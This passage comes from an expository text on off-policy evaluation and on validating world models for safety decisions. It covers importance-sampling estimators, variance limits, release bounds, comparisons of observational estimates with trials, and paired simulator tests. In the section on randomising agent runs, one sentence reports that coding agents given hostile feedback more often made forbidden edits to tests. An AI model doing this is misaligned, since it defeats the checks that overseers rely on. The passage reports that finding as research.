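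Ordinary importance sampling weights each sequence as a whole:

estimate = (1/n) Σ W_H × R

This estimate is correct on average if the probabilities are right, coverage is adequate and there is no confounding. It needs no model of the environment, because the environment's probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel out of the ratio.

Rawat writes out every weight for a log of 12 sequences in which a coin toss decided, in each of four periods, whether to keep or replace an engine. Each single-step weight is 2 if the logged action matches the new policy's choice and 0 if it doesn't. Only one sequence followed the new policy throughout, so its weight is 2⁴ = 16 and the other 11 have a weight of 0. Its total reward was 2.224, so the formula estimates the new policy's value as 16 × 2.224 / 12 = 2.965, while the true value is 2.050.

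Self-normalised importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of sequences:

estimate = Σ (W_H × R) / Σ W_H

For the engine log, this gives 2.224, which is closer. The estimate always falls within the range of recorded outcomes, and it usually varies less. However, it has a bias that disappears only as the log grows, and it is undefined if no logged sequence followed the new policy. With ten periods instead of four, that happened in 21 of Rawat's 40 simulated logs.

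Per-decision importance sampling uses the fact that a decision can't affect rewards that came before it. It weights each reward only by the decisions up to that point:

estimate = (1/n) Σ Σ_t W_t × r_t

This is also correct on average, and dropping the irrelevant weights usually, but not always, reduces the variance. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2020) gives a two-step example in which the variance rises from 0.230 to 0.269 because of how the errors at the two steps are correlated.

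The doubly robust estimator combines weights with a model's predictions. For a single decision in situation s, let q(s, a) be the predicted reward after action a, and let q(s, new) be the average prediction over the actions the new policy might take. The estimate averages the following quantity over the log:

q(s, new) + w × (r − q(s, a))

The first term is the model's own answer, and the second corrects it using the model's errors on the logged cases. The result is correct on average if either the model or the old policy's probabilities are right. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to sequences by applying the correction at every step, working backwards from the last:

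D_t = V(s_t) + w_t × (r_t + D_{t+1} − Q(s_t, a_t)), with D_{H+1} = 0

Here V and Q are the model's predictions of total future reward under the new policy, before and after the action at step t is chosen. If the model is good, the large weights multiply only small errors. With ten periods in the engine problem, this estimator's typical error was 0.36, compared with 4.96 for ordinary importance sampling. The model must be trained on different data from the cases used to correct it.

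An estimator that needs only the model or the probabilities to be right can be accurate on average but still imprecise. In another of Rawat's simulations, combining a correct model with wrong probabilities gave a small average error of 0.08, but the typical error was 6.4, compared with 0.76 when both were right.

Marginalised importance sampling replaces the long product of weights with a ratio of state frequencies:

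estimate = (1/n) Σ Σ_t [d_new(s_t) / d_old(s_t)] × w_t × r_t

Here d_new and d_old are the probabilities of being in state s_t at step t under the new and old policies. *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* (Xie, Ma and Wang, 2019) estimates d_new one step at a time. The method starts with the recorded starting states and, at each step, uses single-step weights to estimate how the new policy would move cases between states. It assumes that the recorded state contains everything about the past that affects the future, and that the log includes every state the new policy can reach.

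When this assumption holds, it greatly reduces the standard error. Over five decisions, always rerouting causes 0.9 failures on average. With 10,000 sequences, the standard error of ordinary importance sampling is about 1.2 failures, so the estimate is useless. If rerouting has no effect on later conditions, the ratio of state frequencies is 1 and the standard error of the marginalised estimate is about 0.03. But if each rerouting also wears out the lines and nobody records the wear, the marginalised estimate will be wrong despite its small standard error.

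### How error grows with the length of a plan

Jiang and Li proved a limit on what any unbiased estimator can achieve when the whole history may matter. Their result covers problems with discrete actions and observations in which the reward comes at the end. The variance of an estimate from one logged sequence is at least

Σ E[W_{t−1}² × Var(V(s_t))], summed from t = 1 to H + 1

In this formula, V(s_t) is the true expected reward under the new policy from that point on, and its variance measures how much chance events at step t can change it. W_0 is 1. The formula multiplies each variance by the square of the weight accumulated so far, so the limit can grow exponentially with the length of the plan. A doubly robust estimator with perfect predictions reaches the limit. For a single decision on the power network, the limit is a standard error of 3.3 points from 1,000 cases, so no unbiased method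 can evaluate the new policy from that log more precisely than about 135 direct trials would.

Liu and colleagues show that the variance of ordinary importance sampling grows at least exponentially with the number of steps whenever the two policies differ, provided that the system settles into a stable long-run pattern and the single-step weights are neither zero nor unlimited. The weight of almost every sequence shrinks towards zero, while a few rare sequences with enormous weights keep the average correct. A log of ordinary size will probably contain none of these rare sequences, and its estimate will be too low. If the outcome is a harm, the error will therefore typically make the new policy look safer than it is.

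Per-decision weights have the same problem if late rewards count nearly as much as early ones. The discount factor is how much a reward counts relative to one a step earlier. The variance grows only with the square of the number of steps if this factor times the largest single-step weight is at most 1. For always rerouting, the largest weight is 10, so each failure would have to count no more than a tenth as much as one a step earlier, which would make little sense for a safety test.

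With marginalised weights, the variance also grows no faster than the square of the number of steps, provided that both the state ratios and the single-step weights have upper limits. This result assumes that the analyst knows the state ratios exactly. Xie and colleagues cover the more realistic case in which they have to be estimated from the log. If the log is large enough, the mean squared error is at most

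(4/n) × τ_a × τ_s × (H × σ² + H³ × R_max²)

Here τ_a is the largest single-step weight, τ_s is the largest state ratio, σ² is an upper bound on the random variation in each reward, and R_max is the largest expected reward per step. Going from five decisions to ten raises this bound about eightfold, but it multiplies the mean squared weight of a whole sequence in the power network by about 5,290. The improvement depends on different histories leading to the same state. For a patient or a long conversation, the state might have to include the entire history. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases no estimator can avoid exponential growth in general.

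Rawat measured the difference in a simulated programme of home visits to families. Each family is at one of five levels of functioning and may receive an extra visit in each period. Under the old policy, the probability of an extra visit is between 20% and 60%, depending on the level. Under the new policy, it is 90% for families at the two neediest levels and 10% for the others.

| Number of decisions | Variance of whole-sequence weight | Variance of state ratio |
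|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.8 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 14.4 | 0.47 |
| 16 | 256 | 1.27 |
| 32 | 73,000 | 2.92 |
| 64 | 5.8 billion | 6.28 |

The variance of the whole-sequence weight grows by a factor of about 1.43 per decision. At 64 decisions, matching one trial of the new policy would take nearly six billion logged sequences. With 500 sequences of that length, the typical error, as a multiple of the true value, was 2.8 for ordinary importance sampling, 2.1 for per-decision weights, 1.2 for the doubly robust estimator, 0.29 for self-normalised weights and 0.13 for marginalised weights.

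Rawat computed these variances exactly. Estimating them from 100,000 simulated sequences gave a lower variance for 64 decisions than for 32, which can't be right. The sequences that account for most of the variance were too rare to appear in the sample. An effective sample size calculated from a real log has the same flaw, because it can be high when the most important sequences are missing.

### Lower bounds as a release test

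A release decision needs more than a best estimate. One approach is to calculate a value that the new policy's true performance exceeds with, say, 95% confidence, and to release the policy only if that value is high enough. Rawat gives a bound from work by Thomas and colleagues in 2015. The analyst scores each sequence by its weight times its reward, which must not be negative, and caps the scores at a number c chosen in advance. The lower bound is then the average capped score minus

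√(2 × v × log(2/α) / n) + 7 × c × log(2/α) / (3 × (n − 1))

where v is the variance of the capped scores and α is the accepted chance of error, such as 5%. The first term reflects the scatter in the data. The second allows for large scores that might be missing from it.

To evaluate the policy of always rerouting, let the reward be 1 when there is no failure. No score can exceed 10, so setting the cap c to 10 changes nothing. Subtracting the two terms, 15.7 and 8.6 points, from the estimated success rate of 82% gives a lower bound of 57.7%. With a thousand decisions, we can therefore guarantee only that the failure rate is below about 42%.

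Capping the weights can only lower the average score, which is cautious when the score represents success. If the score represents harm, capping reduces the contribution of the cases that matter most, so an upper bound on harm needs a true maximum for the weights. In the power network, that maximum is 10. Even if the log contained no failures, adding the same two terms to an estimate of zero would give an upper bound of 8.6%. To lower the bound to one in a million, the operators would need about 86 million decisions without a failure. For five decisions in a row, the largest weight is 100,000, and they would need about 860 billion sequences without a failure. Sharper bounds would reduce these numbers, but not enough to make such a test practical.

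Jiang and Li note that strict bounds are usually too pessimistic in practice, so people use approximate ones based on the normal distribution. They tested a release rule that uses such a bound on a benchmark in which a car has to climb out of a valley. The rule scores each candidate policy by its estimated value minus C standard errors, and keeps the current policy if no candidate scores above the current policy's value. When most candidates were good, the rule gained most with C set to zero, or no safety margin. When they deliberately trained candidates to perform badly, the rule became less safe as C got smaller. The margin may therefore be the only protection against a bad policy, even if it reduces gains in tests where most candidates are good.

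The data used to compute the bound must be separate from the data used to choose the policy. The tests of the Pulse simulator likewise separate the data used to choose what to test from the data used to compute the bound.

Even a carefully randomised log may not be enough to establish whether a simple policy change helps. Rawat describes an evaluation using data from 37 participants in HeartSteps, a trial in which a phone app had a 60% chance of sending an activity suggestion at each of five times a day for 42 days. Sending suggestions only at home or at work appeared to add about 55 steps in the following half hour, or 22% of the average, compared with sending none. The 95% interval for the difference, in log steps, ran from −0.016 to 0.402, so a rule that required a lower bound above zero would have rejected the change.

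### Estimates from a learned model

An analyst can avoid weights by fitting a model to the log, simulating the new policy in it and averaging the results. In Rawat's home-visit simulation, this approach had the smallest error of any method. At 64 decisions, it was off by 2.6% of the true value. But the model had the same five states as the simulated world, so it could represent that world exactly. When Rawat used a misspecified model for 16 decisions, the average error rose from 0.001 to 0.38. In a separate test where the model omitted an interaction between variables, more data stopped helping once most of the error came from the model's bias. Jiang and Li regard this bias as the main weakness of such estimates, because analysts generally can't determine its size from the data.

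The test is circular if the world model being tested also produces the estimate. The harmful model from the first example predicts an 8.4% failure rate after rerouting, so 8.4% of its simulated reroutings fail and the estimate matches the prediction. A second model fitted to the same log is only a slightly better check, because the log's confounding and gaps in coverage would affect it too.

The doubly robust formula makes better use of the world model. If the harmful model supplies the predictions and the log includes the condition, the first term is 8.4% and the correction is 9.6 points, with a standard error of about 3.6 points, for a total of 18%. The correction estimates the model's error under the new policy, which a safety guarantee has to include. This estimate is only as reliable as the weights, so it will often be too noisy to use for long plans.

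Weights are especially impractical for agents built on language models, whose actions are text. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found that the ratios of sequence probabilities between their old and new agents spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. Their system, ADWM, learns a world model from logs of other agents. The new agent chooses an action, the model generates a compressed representation of the next observation by gradually removing noise, and this repeats until the task ends.

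The evaluation of ADWM covered question answering, science tasks, household tasks and online shopping. The policies were versions of an agent with anywhere from none to all of its actions replaced by random ones, so that their quality varied. ADWM's ranking of the policies correlated with the real ranking at between 0.67 and 0.90 in six configurations, with a mean of 0.82. The next best method, self-normalised weighting, had a mean of 0.48, and some of its apparent successes came from numerical rounding.

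This is encouraging for choosing which agents to test first, but it is weaker evidence for safety. Five of the six configurations compared only five policies, and in one of those configurations the 95% interval for the correlation ran from −0.91 to 1. It is also fairly easy to recognise that an agent gets worse as more of its actions become random. A ranking can be perfect even if every predicted failure rate is ten times too low, and the paper provides no bound on the overall error.

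ADWM also steers its generated observations towards ones after which the new agent's later actions are likely. In a real environment, what happens next depends on the history and the action, not on the agent's later preferences. The steering may help with ranking, but it is a reason not to treat the simulated runs as predictions of what an action would cause.

### Logs that contain more than the new policy can see

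A deployed system sometimes has less information than the people whose decisions trained it. For example, a hospital may have recorded patients' incomes but forbid a decision tool from using them. *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) studies how to evaluate a policy in this situation. Deleting the unavailable variables from the log to match the information the new system will have brings back confounding that the evaluation could have removed by using the full log.

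Suppose the power network's new controller doesn't receive the strain reading. The correct weight still divides by the operators' probability of rerouting given the full record, which is 90% or 10%, and the estimate is 18%. If the analyst deletes the strain column, the operators appear to reroute half the time in every case. Each rerouting then has a weight of 2, the 42 failures count as 84, and the estimate falls back to 8.4%.

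Kim and colleagues combine the correct weights with a doubly robust estimator. In simulations with 8,000 sequences of five decisions, deleting the variables led to worse policies as confounding increased, and the 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. Their method performed much better.

They also estimate how much worse a policy is when the information is missing. They learn two policies from one part of the log, one with the extra variables and one without, and compare them on the rest. In a simulator of Alzheimer's disease, deleting the variables made little difference to the quality of the learned policy. But giving the deployed policy the disease subtype improved its value by about 6 points, while each of the other five withheld variables added almost nothing.

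### Randomising inside an agent's runs

Developers who control an AI agent can create a log in which the probability of each decision is known. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, toss a coin at each eligible point in an agent's run. In a customer-service benchmark, each toss determines whether a reviewer checks a proposed tool call, such as cancelling an order, or the call goes straight through. This randomization rules out confounding without requiring access to the agent's internal state.

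One such dataset can be used to estimate several effects. The coin tosses give a fairly direct estimate of the effect of reviewing a call while later reviews remain random. It is harder to estimate the effect of reviewing a call and then never intervening again, or the benefit of a complete policy such as reviewing every cancellation. The difficulty is again the length of the run. With ten eligible calls, only one run in 1,024 will match any particular sequence of ten assignments. Sawarni and colleagues therefore model how the effect of an intervention depends on the situation, which adds assumptions that the coin tosses do not guarantee.

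In the customer-service benchmark, review was estimated to improve task success for several types of order handling. In a second benchmark, the effects differed between agents and capabilities. In a third, coding agents were randomly given hostile feedback, which made forbidden edits to the tests more likely in some situations, including when the agent had nearly finished but faced contradictory tests. An average over whole runs would hide these differences, which a system needs to take into account when deciding which actions to allow.

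### Small changes to current practice

Variance is a much smaller problem when the new policy resembles the old one. Suppose the operators increase rerouting under strain from 10% to 12% of cases and change nothing else. The weights are 1.2 for rerouting under strain, 0.98 for not rerouting under strain, and 1 in calm conditions. The mean squared weight is 1.002, so 10,000 sequences of five decisions are worth about 9,890 direct trials, and 10,000 sequences of 100 decisions are still worth about 8,000. Xie and colleagues' bound similarly implies that long plans are hardly more difficult to evaluate from the log than from direct trials if the ratios exceed 1 by only about 1/H.

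*What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (Qiu, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in Chronos LTV, a system Uber built to estimate how late food deliveries affect customers' later behaviour. The system estimates how much long-run value changes per small change in the delay rate. For each order, it uses the probability of a delay on that order alone and adds up the customer's outcomes over the next K days. It never multiplies weights across orders, so the variance does not explode, even though customers' satisfaction and plans are hidden. The method requires that delays be effectively random given the recorded details of the order, and that their effects fade with time.

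Uber's own results are confidential, so Qiu and colleagues tested the system on a simulated market with 100,000 customers. Faster dispatch reduced the delay rate by 4.15 percentage points and, in a simulated long-term experiment, raised customer value by 5.8%. Chronos predicted an increase of 5.3% with K set to 56 days and 5.6% with K set to 70 days. A plain comparison of delayed and punctual orders predicted 61% and 76%. Replacing only Chronos's method of estimating delay probabilities with a neural network gave about 17% and 20%, roughly three times the true effect. The simulated delays satisfied the assumption about randomness by design, so the test did not show whether real delays do.

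A slope is reliable only near the policy that produced the data. Rerouting slightly more often under strain might be harmless because the lines have time to cool, while rerouting every time might burn them out. The log can support a precise estimate of the first policy's effect even if it contains almost no evidence about the second.

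## How predictions from past data compare with later trials

Off-policy evaluation and the other corrections rest on assumptions that researchers can't confirm from the records. When an action has also been tested in a randomised trial, researchers can estimate its effect from past data as if the trial's result were unknown, then compare the two. They have done this for job training, advertising, drugs and school subsidies, and the accuracy of their estimates has varied widely.

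### Job training

The economist Robert LaLonde published the best-known comparison in 1986. The National Supported Work programme had offered people with very poor job prospects up to a year of training and chosen at random who received it. LaLonde kept the earnings of the trained group, replaced the randomised control group with people from two national surveys, and adjusted for the differences between the groups with seven regression methods. The methods had to estimate only what the trainees would have earned without training, since their actual earnings were known.

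Imbens and Xu (2024) recount in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* that the trial showed gains of about $886 a year for men and $851 for women. Estimates that used the survey groups for comparison varied widely, and many were large and negative. Men in the two surveys had earned about $14,000 and $19,000 in 1975, compared with $3,000 for men in the trial. Checking how well each method fitted the data did little to identify which methods came close to the trial's results.

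In 1999 Dehejia and Wahba got better results. They used only the men whose 1974 earnings were also on record, for whom the trial showed a gain of $1,794. They compared these men only with survey respondents who had a similar estimated probability of joining the programme, and their estimates came close to the trial's. Imbens and Xu repeated the exercise with a range of modern estimators. Several estimates were again close to $1,794 with one survey, but with the second survey they ranged from $4 to $2,420. When they kept only the men with close counterparts in the second survey, the trial showed a gain of $306 and all the survey-based estimates were negative, though chance could explain the difference.

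They also ran a placebo test, which measures the apparent effect of an action on something it can't have affected, in this case what people earned in 1975, before the training started. The randomised comparison correctly gave an effect near zero, but every survey-based estimate was large and negative. The trainees therefore differed from the people they were compared with in ways that the other variables did not capture, and the match with $1,794 may be largely due to luck.

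The power network's operators could run a placebo test on their log without a trial. If rerouting at noon appears to reduce failures at eleven, the log is confounded. Passing the test would be weaker evidence that the log is free of confounding, because the strain on the network might have begun at half past eleven, too late to affect failures at eleven.

Estimates using the survey that matched the trial's average effect were still wrong for particular kinds of men. The estimated effects for men with different characteristics ranged from −$236 to $3,817 in the trial data, but from −$5,667 to $7,102 using the survey. A system that approves actions case by case would need these more detailed estimates.

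### Advertising on Facebook

LaLonde had a few hundred trainees and not much information about them. Gordon and colleagues had many more people and more information about each in *Close Enough?* (2022), which covers 663 large advertising experiments at Facebook. They tried to recover each experiment's result from the data that a large advertising platform normally logs. One method matched people with a similar probability of seeing the ad. The other, double machine learning, combined flexible models of who sees an ad with models of what people do afterwards.

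The table shows the median lift, which is the percentage by which the ads increased an outcome, at three stages on the way to a purchase.

| Stage | Experiments | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Both methods overestimated the ads' effect severalfold, and using deep learning did not fix this. Facebook selects the audience for each ad through complex processes that keep changing, and the logged data were not enough to correct for that selection. Predictions from logs of an AI system's own actions may have the same problem, since a system that picks actions for their expected results creates the same kind of selection.

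### Drug trials copied from insurance claims

RCT-DUPLICATE, a project at Harvard Medical School, tried to copy 32 drug trials using American insurance claims. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) describes the procedure. The team chose trials whose treatments, outcomes and entry criteria they could find in claims data. Without looking at outcomes by treatment, they checked that there were enough patients and that matching would make the groups similar. Then they registered a protocol, matched patients on more than 100 characteristics, and compared each result with the trial's.

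| Trials | Number | Correlation with trial results | Estimate inside the trial's 95% interval | Same verdict on statistical significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 32 | 0.82 | 66% | 75% |
| Closer copies | 16 | 0.93 | 88% | 94% |
| Looser copies | 16 | 0.53 | 50% | 56% |

A study using insurance claims data matched the trial less closely when, for example, the data measured the outcome poorly or patients in ordinary care stopped the drug early. The two studies then partly measured different things, so confounding was not necessarily the reason their results disagreed.

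These results are much better than Facebook's, but some of the agreement was there before matching. For 30 of the trials, Wang and Schneeweiss also list the estimate before matching. Thirteen of these unmatched estimates were inside the trial's interval, compared with 21 after matching. Some of the failures were also serious. In IMPACT, a trial of treatments for chronic lung disease, the treatment lowered the rate of the main outcome by 15%, but the claims data showed a 13% increase, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

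### What the successful comparisons had in common

For job training, the quality of the comparison group mattered most. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Todd and Wolpin, 2023) summarises work by Heckman and colleagues on a later training experiment. Estimates matched the experiment only when participants and non-participants appeared in the same data sources and lived in the same local labour markets, and when the data recorded in detail what influenced their decision to join.

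*Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, a follow-up by Heyard and colleagues, found that three features of a drug trial explained much of the disagreement in RCT-DUPLICATE. Agreement was worse when treatment began in hospital, when patients had to stop an existing treatment on entering the trial, and when the drug took a long time to work. Analysts can judge all three before seeing any estimate, so these features could help them decide which new predictions to trust.

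Differences between trials and their observational copies explain less of the disagreement in a wider set of studies. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) collected 106 pairs of trials and copies. The correlation between their results was 0.58 overall and 0.83 for the 62 closer copies. A model that combined delayed effects, hospital treatment and differences in the share of men explained only about 10% of the variation in agreement, and the rest came from other factors or chance.

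### A subsidy that the model had never seen

In all these cases, the records included people who had received the treatment, but a world model will often have to predict the effect of an action that nobody has tried. Todd and Wolpin tested a model on such an action in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model* (2003), a working paper that became *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (2006).

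In 1997 Mexico began PROGRESA, a programme that paid poor rural families whose children attended school. To evaluate it, the government randomly assigned 320 villages to the programme and 186 to a control group. Schooling was already free, so researchers could not estimate the effect of a subsidy from past differences in its price. Todd and Wolpin used differences in children's wages instead, because a family that sends a child to school gives up what the child could earn.

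In a simplified version with one child, the family values schooling at α + ε, where α is an average and ε varies between families with a normal distribution of standard deviation σ. The child could earn w, so the family chooses school if α + ε is at least w. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution,

P(school) = 1 − Φ((w − α) / σ)

A subsidy b changes this to

P(school) = 1 − Φ((w − b − α) / σ)

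The subsidy therefore has the same effect as lowering the wage by b. Suppose 60% of children attend school in a place where they could earn 100 pesos, and 75% attend in a place where they could earn 60. The model predicts that a 40-peso subsidy in the higher-wage place would raise attendance there to 75%. This prediction assumes that wages differ for reasons unrelated to how much parents value school, and that parents treat a peso of subsidy like a peso of lost wages.

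In the full model, a couple decides each year whether to have another child, and whether each child aged 6 to 15 goes to school, stays at home or, from age 12, works for pay. Todd and Wolpin fitted it to 1,362 control households and to 1,949 households in the programme villages, using only data from before the payments for the latter. They then simulated the programme households with the subsidy and compared the results with actual attendance in the first year of payments.

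Holding out a whole treatment group is a harder test than holding out random records, because a confounded model can still predict random records well. Keane and Wolpin (2007), in *Exploring the Usefulness of a Nonrandom Holdout Sample for Model Validation*, recommend holding out data that differ in the policy the model has to forecast. Because the villages were randomised, the two groups differ only by chance apart from the subsidy, so any forecast error too large to be chance is due to the model.

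Modellers often revise a model until it fits the data, and Todd and Wolpin chose their formula for parents' preferences partly in this way. Schorfheide and Wolpin later showed formally that holding data back can help when modellers do this, although an ideal Bayesian would use all the data for fitting. In their numerical example, the best choice was to hold back half the sample and let the modellers see only the treatment group or only the control group.

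### What the model got right and wrong

For children aged 12 to 15, the model predicted attendance of 74.9% for girls and 77.1% for boys, and the actual rates were 74.4% and 76.3%. The errors were larger in narrower groups. At ages 14 and 15, the prediction was 6 percentage points too low for girls and 4.4 points too high for boys. For children who had finished grade 6 but were behind in school, the prediction was 7.2 points too high for girls and 8.4 points too high for boys, although these groups were small.

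Attendance is also easier to predict than the subsidy's effect on it. For girls aged 12 to 15, the predicted effect was 10.1 points, and three analyses of the experiment gave estimates between 7.9 and 10.3. However, Todd and Wolpin calculated the 10.1 by subtracting actual attendance without the subsidy from predicted attendance with it. The model's predictions of attendance without the subsidy were up to 5 points too low for this age group, so subtracting those instead would generally have given a larger effect.

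For boys, the model predicted an effect about as large as for girls, while the experiment found a smaller one that was mostly not statistically significant. The model still predicted boys' final attendance about correctly because it underestimated their starting attendance and overestimated the increase, and the two errors roughly cancelled. A test for action licensing should therefore compare the predicted change with the measured change. The mismatch for boys may be partly chance, since the measured effect was about as large as for girls when the analysis included families that owned land, which Todd and Wolpin had left out of the model.

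### From the tested policy to an untested one

After checking the model, Todd and Wolpin used it to design a better subsidy. Nearly all children already attended grades 3 to 5, so payments for those grades could do little to raise attendance there. But the model predicted that dropping these payments would lose about 30% of the subsidy's gain in schooling for girls and 33% for boys, because the extra family income helps keep older children in school. Moving the money to grade 6 and above, at the same total cost, would add 0.14 years of schooling for girls and 0.11 for boys compared with the original subsidy. This would increase the original gain, about 0.54 years for both, by roughly a quarter.

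The holdout test supports this prediction less than the overall match suggests. The new policy depends on children who have finished primary school and might stay on if the payment were larger. The model clearly overestimated attendance for part of that group, the children who were behind but had finished grade 6. *Education Choices in Mexico* (Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago, 2009) gives the prediction some support. It uses a quite different model of the same experiment, which also implies large gains from the switch, according to Todd and Wolpin's later review. But a trial of one payment schedule can't show directly how families would respond to another.

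Predictions about other policies depend on parts of the model that the trial barely tested. Todd and Wolpin simulated a single bonus of 30,000 pesos for finishing grade 9. In the simulation, the share of children who finished grade 9 rose by about ten percentage points, but fewer children completed grade 6 than with no programme. This prediction depends on how families plan for a reward several years away, whereas the subsidy in the trial paid them throughout the school years.

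Some effects can't show up in the control group. In their review, Todd and Wolpin give the example of a welfare payment that some people refuse out of shame. Nobody in the control group is offered the payment, so the group's data don't show the effect of shame. A model fitted to those data would predict too many acceptances. Modellers can instead fit the model to the treatment group and hold out the control group, but then they have to assume that the shame would be the same under a new policy.

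### Whether the analysts already knew the answer

In most of these comparisons, the trial's result was already public, so analysts could keep adjusting their methods until they matched it, or publish only the matches. Dehejia and Wahba knew the trial's result, and Smith and Todd later found that Dehejia and Wahba's success depended heavily on which men they included. Todd and Wolpin fitted their model without the subsidised households, which protects against overfitting to those households' data. But Todd had already co-written an analysis of the subsidy's effect on enrolment, so knowing the answer could still have influenced the model. Selecting for matches is a much poorer explanation for the Facebook results, because the methods failed there.

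RCT-DUPLICATE's registered protocols limited tuning, although the team decided only afterwards which trials it had copied closely and which loosely. The project also predicted the results of two trials before those results were public. The predictions were hazard ratios, meaning the rate of the outcome in one group divided by the rate in the other. For CAROLINA, a trial of diabetes drugs, the claims data gave 0.91 and the trial gave 0.98. For PRONOUNCE, a trial of prostate cancer drugs, the figures were 1.35 and 1.28. Both predictions were close, but neither test was demanding, because even the unmatched estimates of 0.92 and 1.70 lay inside the trials' 95% intervals (0.84 to 1.14 and 0.59 to 2.79).

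The wider evidence is mixed. Wang and colleagues found that studies with registered protocols agreed with the trials no better or worse than the others did, which counts slightly against the objection. But only 17 of their 49 studies had a public protocol, and researchers could have known a published result before registering. Wang and colleagues also cite Hemkens and colleagues' analysis of 16 comparisons in which the observational study came out before the trial. Those studies overstated the treatments' effect on mortality by a factor of 1.31 on average, whereas the copies made after the trials showed almost no average bias. Tuning could explain the difference, but so could better design, since the earlier studies did not set out to copy a particular trial. Only more predictions made in advance can settle this. *Assessing the use of observational methods and real-world data* (Wallach, Deng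 and colleagues, 2023) describes one such effort, in which researchers emulated two trials that were still running.

### Using a track record to judge a new prediction

RCT-DUPLICATE's stated reasoning, quoted in slides from Duke University (2022), is that consistent agreement with trials would justify confidence in similar studies where no trial exists. Measuring how much confidence is justified requires the spread of past errors as well as their average. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* pooled 29 reviews and found little average difference between observational and randomised results, but 43.2% of the comparisons differed by an amount it classed as extreme.

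Wang and Schneeweiss's results allow a rough estimate of how far a new claims study might be from the true hazard ratio. In the 29 pairs with usable ratios, the average difference is close to zero. After subtracting the variation that chance would produce in both studies, the remaining errors have a standard deviation of about 0.15 on the logarithmic scale. Suppose a new claims study, so large that sampling error is negligible, gives a hazard ratio of 0.80. If its error comes from the same distribution, the 95% range for the true ratio is about 0.59 to 1.08, even though the study's own confidence interval would be very narrow. To be confident that the drug does not raise the risk, a regulator would need an estimate of about 0.74 or lower.

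This adjustment is valid only if the new prediction resembles the past ones. The project chose trials that researchers could plausibly replicate with claims data, so its errors are a poor guide to how far off predictions would be for drugs given in hospital. They are an even worse guide for a surgical procedure or a change in how a power network reroutes load.

A track record can also fail to show that a planner tends to favour actions the model overrates. Suppose a planner compares 100 treatments that all do nothing, and each prediction has an independent error with the same standard deviation of 0.15. The best-looking treatment will typically appear to cut the rate of the outcome by about 31%. The average error over all 100 is still zero, so a track record built from ordinary treatments would not show this problem. A more relevant record would come from letting the planner choose treatments,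 running trials on a random sample of its choices, and measuring the prediction errors for that sample.

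## Testing actions in environments that can be reset

A physics simulator can save its complete state and restore it later, and so can many sandboxes, which are test environments with no intended connection to the real system. Testers can then try two actions from exactly the same starting point and see both potential outcomes. A log never contains both, and even a randomised drug trial has to compare different people, because a patient who has taken one drug cannot go back and take the other instead.

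### Two actions from one saved state

*Do-JEPA* (Resani and Shi, 2026) describes the procedure for robot simulators. Testers save the full state, including the state of the random number generator, and run the simulator forward with one action. They then restore the saved state and run it again with a reference action, often doing nothing. Everything else is the same in both runs, so any difference between the outcomes is the effect of the action. To test a world model, they give it the same starting observations and the same two actions, subtract one prediction from the other, and compare the predicted difference with the one in the simulator.

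Resetting removes confounding because the testers try both actions in every state. The power network's operators mostly rerouted when the network was calm, which made rerouting look safe. In a copy of the network that could be reset, testers would run every strained state once with rerouting and once without, even if nobody had recorded the strain. Because both runs start from the same state, the two groups being compared are identical at the start, rather than just similar on average as they would be under random assignment.

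Using the same random numbers in both runs also makes the test more precise. Suppose testers try 1,000 states, half calm and half strained, and rerouting never prevents a failure. The standard error of the estimated effect would be about 0.8 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for two separate groups of 1,000.

The harmful model from the first example would fail this test badly. It predicts that rerouting lowers the failure rate by 9.8 points, but rerouting raises it by 7. Its error of 16.8 points is 2.4 times the size of the real effect. A model that predicted no effect would be wrong by only 7 points.

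A paired test covers only the states, actions and number of steps that testers try. An untested action could have any effect without changing the results, which is also why past records cannot certify a model. The Pulse study has 25 possible actions each hour, so testers would need 390,625 runs from each starting state to cover every four-hour plan. Rare harms also require many runs. To show with 95% confidence that an action causes harm less than once in a million times, testers need about three million runs without any harm, which may be feasible in a fast simulator but not on a robot.

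The environment is usually a simulator, so passing the test shows that the world model matches the simulator, and both could be wrong about the real world. Testers can put objects back in place on a real table, but Resani and Shi warn that real trials don't share exactly the same state or the same random disturbances. The measured differences are therefore noisy and may be biased.

### Three gates for a latent world model

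Many world models compress each image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predict how those numbers will change. Testers need a readout, a formula that converts the latent state into something they can check, such as speed. If the converted prediction is wrong, the model may have failed to represent speed in the first place, the readout may be too crude, or the model may have mispredicted the effect of the action. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, separates these possibilities with three gates:

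1. Capture: a readout trained on encoded images from the environment must recover the current value of the quantity from new images.

2. Real-effect resolution: testers carry out the paired actions, encode the images that actually follow, and apply the readout. It must detect the actions' real effect.

3. Propagation: the model predicts the latent states that the same actions will produce, without seeing the later images. Testers apply the readout to these predictions and compare the result with the real effect, with a forecast of no effect, and with what the readout recovers from the actual images.

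Vakalis interprets the third gate's result only for models that pass the first two gates. If a model fails either one, the test supports no conclusion about its predictions.

The main experiment tested three trained versions of LeWorldModel, which learns from video without a reward signal, on a simulated runner called Cheetah. The quantity tested was the speed of the runner's torso after five steps. Vakalis fixed the readouts and thresholds in advance, then scored each version on 96 groups of cases, with three starting states and six pairs of actions per group. Two further experiments used a different model, PreJEPA, and a different task, Finger Spin.

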